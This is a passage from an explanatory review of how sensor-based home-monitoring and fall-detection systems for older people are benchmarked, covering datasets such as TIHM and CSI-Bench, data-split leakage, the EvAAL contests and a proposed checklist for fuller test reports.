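The older recordings contain unmarked sensor faults, so a program that misses an activity because a sensor was dead loses as many points as one that misreads a good signal.

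For *TIHM*, Palermo, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded the people these systems are meant to help. Of the 56 participants, 39 were over 80, and 41 lived with a partner, so their motion data mix two people's movements. When a rule or an early model raised an alert, a monitoring team contacted the household and marked the alert as true or false. Nobody checked the hours without alerts. The researchers' own test therefore counts an episode of agitation that the early model missed as ordinary time, and a better program would lose points for detecting it.

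Gaps in the TIHM data are easier to see. When the data-collection server failed on 14 June 2019, recorded movement dropped sharply across the whole study. Palermo and colleagues deliberately replaced missing values with zero in their test to show how gaps affect a model.

Mou and colleagues searched the TIHM dataset for signs of delirium, a sudden state of confusion, by comparing each day with the ten before it. They dropped a comparison if the day itself had missing data or if at least five of the earlier ten days were missing. The typical participant lost a fifth of the possible comparisons, and one lost 97 per cent. Only 13 of the 56 people qualified for the analysis, probably in part because just 17 had any sleep data. Two programs, both set to flag about 15 per cent of days, agreed on between 0 and 40 per cent of the flagged days, depending on the person. TIHM has no labels for delirium,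 so there is no way to tell from the data which was right.

In the Wi-Fi sensing benchmark *CSI-Bench* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), volunteers put ordinary devices, such as smart plugs and speakers, wherever they liked. This gives more variety than a laboratory, though the 461 hours of data are spread over 26 places, an average of less than 18 hours in each. The researchers used only devices whose signals were good enough in an initial test, then removed samples with dropouts, irregular timing or a flat signal. This makes it easier to compare programs, but a service in a real home would have to cope with such samples. *Less is More* (2026) has over 300 hours of data from nine small transmitters, all in one residential space of five by four metres.

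### How the split changes a score

Researchers train a program on part of a recording and test it on the rest. How they divide it, known as the split, can affect the result more than the choice of program.

*DISCOVER* cuts recordings into windows of 20 consecutive sensor readings, each starting one reading after the previous one. The 433,665 readings from Milan give 433,646 windows. Suppose a researcher trains on a random 80 per cent of these and tests on the rest. Each test window has two neighbours that each share 19 of its 20 readings, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. So 96 per cent of the test windows have a near-copy in the training data. A program could score well by memorising the training windows and copying the label of the closest match.

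Even if a researcher keeps only a random tenth of the windows and then splits those at random, 57 per cent of the test windows still share at least 15 readings with a training window. *DISCOVER* also keeps a random tenth for training, but avoids this overlap by holding back whole days for testing. Shi and colleagues go further and use blocks of 20 days, because one day in a home often resembles the next.

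A benchmark can test a program on new days from the same home it was trained on. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of measurements over time, gives the example of HouseTwenty, a dataset for recognising electricity use. Its training and test cases are pieces of one household's recording, so a high score shows that a program works with that household's appliances and routine, but is little help in choosing a system for other homes.

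Leaving people out of the training data can have a much larger effect. *FuseFi* (2025), a paper on recognising activities through Wi-Fi, reports that a program was right 96.9 per cent of the time when samples from all eight people were used in both training and testing, but 41.6 per cent of the time when each person was left out of the training in turn. On another dataset, its score fell from 89.6 to 43.2 per cent.

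The researchers then gave the program five labelled samples of each activity from the new person, about two minutes in all, and retrained only its last layer. Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent, and to 94.7 per cent with four minutes of samples. This is encouraging for activities that a resident can perform on request, but an installer cannot collect samples of falls this way from a frail resident. Two minutes of samples also do not show whether the retrained program will stay accurate after the resident rearranges the room.

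CSI-Bench has separate tests for unseen people, places and devices. The table gives the accuracy of one model on two of its tasks.

| Test data | Recognising five activities | Estimating distance in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar people, places and devices | 88% | 86% |
| Unseen device | 62% | 31% |
| Unseen place | 55% | 30% |
| Unseen person | 55% | 30% |

Random guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time on the distance task, so the model had learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere. The rows for unseen places and unseen people are nearly identical, possibly because these two tasks had only six people and six places. If each person recorded at home, both tests held back the same data.

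For fall detection, the models were right 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues did not define an unseen-home test for that task, so the most important figure for older people comes from the easier kind of split.

### EvAAL, a contest in a furnished flat

Even a perfect data split cannot show how long a system takes to install. EvAAL, a European competition for assisted-living technology, tried to score factors like this as well as accuracy. The EU-funded universAAL project started it, and the first contest took place in 2011 in a living lab in Valencia. Barsocchi, Chessa and colleagues write in *Evaluating AAL Solutions Through Competitive Benchmarking* that they began with locating a person indoors because they thought complete assisted-living systems were still too complicated to compare.

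An actor walked through the flat, stepping on floor marks in time with a chime, so that the judges knew where he was. Carpets hid the marks until each team had finished installing its equipment. Every system had to report his position twice a second. In 2012, EvAAL added a contest for recognising seven activities, including falls. These were the weights:

| Criterion | Locating, 2011 | Locating, 2013 | Activities, 2012 | Activities, 2013 |
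|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Availability | 17% | 20% | – | – |
| Delay | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| Installation effort | 22% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| User acceptance | 22% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Fit with other systems | 11% | 15% | 15% | 10% |

Availability was the share of expected positions that arrived on time. The judges also wanted to include cost but gave up because nobody could predict what a prototype would cost once it was in production.

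The criteria other than accuracy changed the result. In 2011 the Austrian Institute of Technology had the most accurate system, with 8.45 points out of 10, but it delivered only about 14 per cent of its positions on time and came second. The University of Salamanca won with 5.96 points for accuracy, almost perfect availability and an installation time in the quickest class. The second most accurate system scored zero for installation and came third.

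*Competitive Live Evaluation of Activity-recognition Systems*, by Gjoreski, Kozina and colleagues, describes the system that won the activity contest in 2013. The system, from Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, used two accelerometers sewn into clothing. Its F1 score was 94 per cent in the laboratory but 69 per cent in Valencia, where the actor leaned far back when he sat and the program classified most of his sitting as lying down. The laboratory test used people whose data had not been used in training, but all ten had followed the same script and sat fairly upright.

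A system from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Utah lost much less, falling from 74 to 72 per cent. Its designers had trained it on people who moved freely, and they adjusted it to each new user. But radio interference in the flat disabled the part that located the actor. The team spent all its installation time on repairs, scored zero for installation and finished second in 2012, although its system was the most accurate.

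EvAAL tested upkeep only through interviews. According to EvAAL's *Detailed Evaluation Criteria*, judges asked whether batteries lasted more than three months and whether the system needed recalibration when the furniture changed. A team that replied "not true, but we are already working on it" got three points out of four. The longest run lasted about ten minutes, which is too short to test reliability. A system that crashed once a day would finish such a run without crashing more than 99 per cent of the time.

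The universAAL project ended at the start of 2014, and EvAAL stopped organising contests for lack of money (Potortì, Crivello and Palumbo, 2018, *The EvAAL evaluation framework and the IPIN competitions*). IPIN, a conference on indoor positioning, adopted the method for its own competition but scored only accuracy. It moved the contest from a flat to large buildings and stopped teams from installing equipment. The 2026 competition still scored location error. In its online contests, IPIN typically replays the data at a third of normal speed and accepts occasional delays of up to 30 seconds, which suits a comparison of algorithms but would hide a slow alarm.

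### Recent tests with faults built in

*Ubi-AAL* (Cámara, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a test problem for designers of systems that reconfigure themselves. It describes Stella, a fictional woman of 78 who lives alone with sensors and a service robot, and the relatives, doctor and carers who support her. Six scenarios cover things that can go wrong. If a sensor fails, the system should restart or isolate it and tell the right person. If Stella's blood pressure readings change, the system has to work out whether her health has changed, the sensor has lost its calibration or the model is at fault. If someone does not act on time, another person should step in.

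Ubi-AAL also includes these scenarios as formal rules, so that software can search for conflicts. One rule requires the system to open a call within a minute of a request, and another forbids calls during quiet hours. The two conflict if a carer requests a call during quiet hours after a worrying change in Stella's vital signs. Designers would benefit from finding that conflict before an emergency. But Ubi-AAL contains no recordings from homes and gives no scores, so it can test whether a plan for a failed sensor is consistent, but not whether a program would notice the failure.

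Other recent work alters recorded data and measures the effect, as Borhani and colleagues did when they injected faults to test Tureis. *LastAct* (2026) draws a resident's path through the home on a 32-by-32 grid. In tests on four homes, its designers shifted the sensors' positions on the grid without retraining the model. Small shifts had little effect on the scores, but larger ones lowered them.

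The shifts were modest. At the strongest setting, the typical error was 1.7 squares in each direction, or about half a metre in a home ten metres across. The sensor's signals also stayed the same, so the test is more like using an inaccurate floor plan than moving a detector to another room. When a detector has been moved, *LastAct* recommends updating the plan and recalibrating the model. *CARE* also includes tests with corrupted and repositioned sensors, again without retraining.

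*ActivityNarrated* (2026) trains a model on wearable sensors in 15 positions on the body, then tests it with only a few, such as those on the thigh and wrist. Training on all 15 made the model more robust to missing sensors than training on only those few. *WiFi-TTA-Bench* (2026) tests whether a Wi-Fi model does harm by adapting itself to a changed setting. Any monitor that keeps learning in the home carries this risk.

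### What a fuller test report would contain

The list below draws together the studies so far and is not a published standard. No single study covers all eight items, but each item has at least a partial example among them.

| Item | What the test report would give | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Results per home | Scores for every home, including the worst | Au-Yeung and colleagues, for sensor data in nine homes |
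| Unseen home | Scores in homes that supplied no training data | Shi and colleagues, who trained in Aruba and tested in Milan |
| Injected faults | Scores after each kind of fault, including a dead hub | Borhani and colleagues, for individual sensors |
| Moved sensor | Scores after a sensor changes rooms and nobody updates the list | ElHady and colleagues, who tried to detect moved sensors |
| Weeks without maintenance | Which parts still work after a set period with no visits | Hnat and colleagues, by accident |
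| Uptime | Share of time in which the whole system works in each home | Mora and colleagues, for single sensors |
| False alarms per day | A count over months, with visitors included | *Radar placement for fall detection*, in one apartment |
| Time to repair | Time from the start of a fault until the system works again | Hnat and colleagues, in rough terms |

Results for each home matter because an average depends on which homes are included. Fiori and colleagues left one home out of a public collection because earlier researchers had found it too easy. That was a reasonable decision and they disclosed it, but a supplier could just as easily leave out a difficult home.

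Nobody in these studies deliberately stopped maintenance to see what would happen. Hnat and colleagues came closest when they stopped displaying alerts on their laboratory wall and failures of whole sensor groups increased. A planned test could leave 20 homes without maintenance for eight weeks, with a working pendant alarm in each. If every home has six detectors and each fails on average once in 730 days, the chance that all six last 56 days is e^(−6 × 56 ÷ 730), or 63 per cent. About seven of the 20 homes would therefore lose at least one detector, not counting unplugged hubs. When visits resumed, the researchers could measure how long each repair took.

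### Cost, privacy and tuning to the test

A small company could not afford to repeat a 24-week test in 20 homes for every software update. Such a test adds up to about nine years of monitoring and, at the rate Choi and colleagues recorded, would need around 37 unplanned visits if maintenance continued throughout. Even if every resident fell as often as the people over 90 in Fleming and Brayne's study, there would be only about 22 falls. If the system detected 80 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points.

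Much of the list costs less, though, because a developer can use existing recordings to report results per home, test the system on a home left out of training, inject faults and simulate a moved sensor. The developer could run those tests before each update and add a longer trial when the sensors or the hub change. For falls, recordings such as FARSEEING can supply more real events than a small trial, at least for wearable sensors.

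Privacy limits what researchers can share. Even without a name attached, motion data show when a person sleeps, goes to the bathroom and leaves home. Palermo and colleagues published age bands instead of ages and withheld the information that some participants did not want to share. Junca and Junca kept their bedroom recordings private because they contained conversations. A hospital or university could hold the recordings, run developers' programs on them and publish only the scores. Outsiders would then find it harder to work out why a program had failed, so the institution would also need to publish an error log with private details removed.

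Developers may also tune their programs to any fixed test. For that reason, EvAAL kept the actor's path secret until just before each run. But its activity contest used the same flat in Valencia in both years, and teams from Seville and Chiba entered twice, so they could prepare for the building. A benchmark for home monitoring would need new homes in each round and some faults that developers had not been told about in advance.

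Developers can improve one figure by making another worse, so a report should give the false-alarm rate and the share of real falls detected, both measured at the same setting. It should also describe how uptime was measured, because a system can look available all month if its supplier counts a hub as working whenever nobody has complained.
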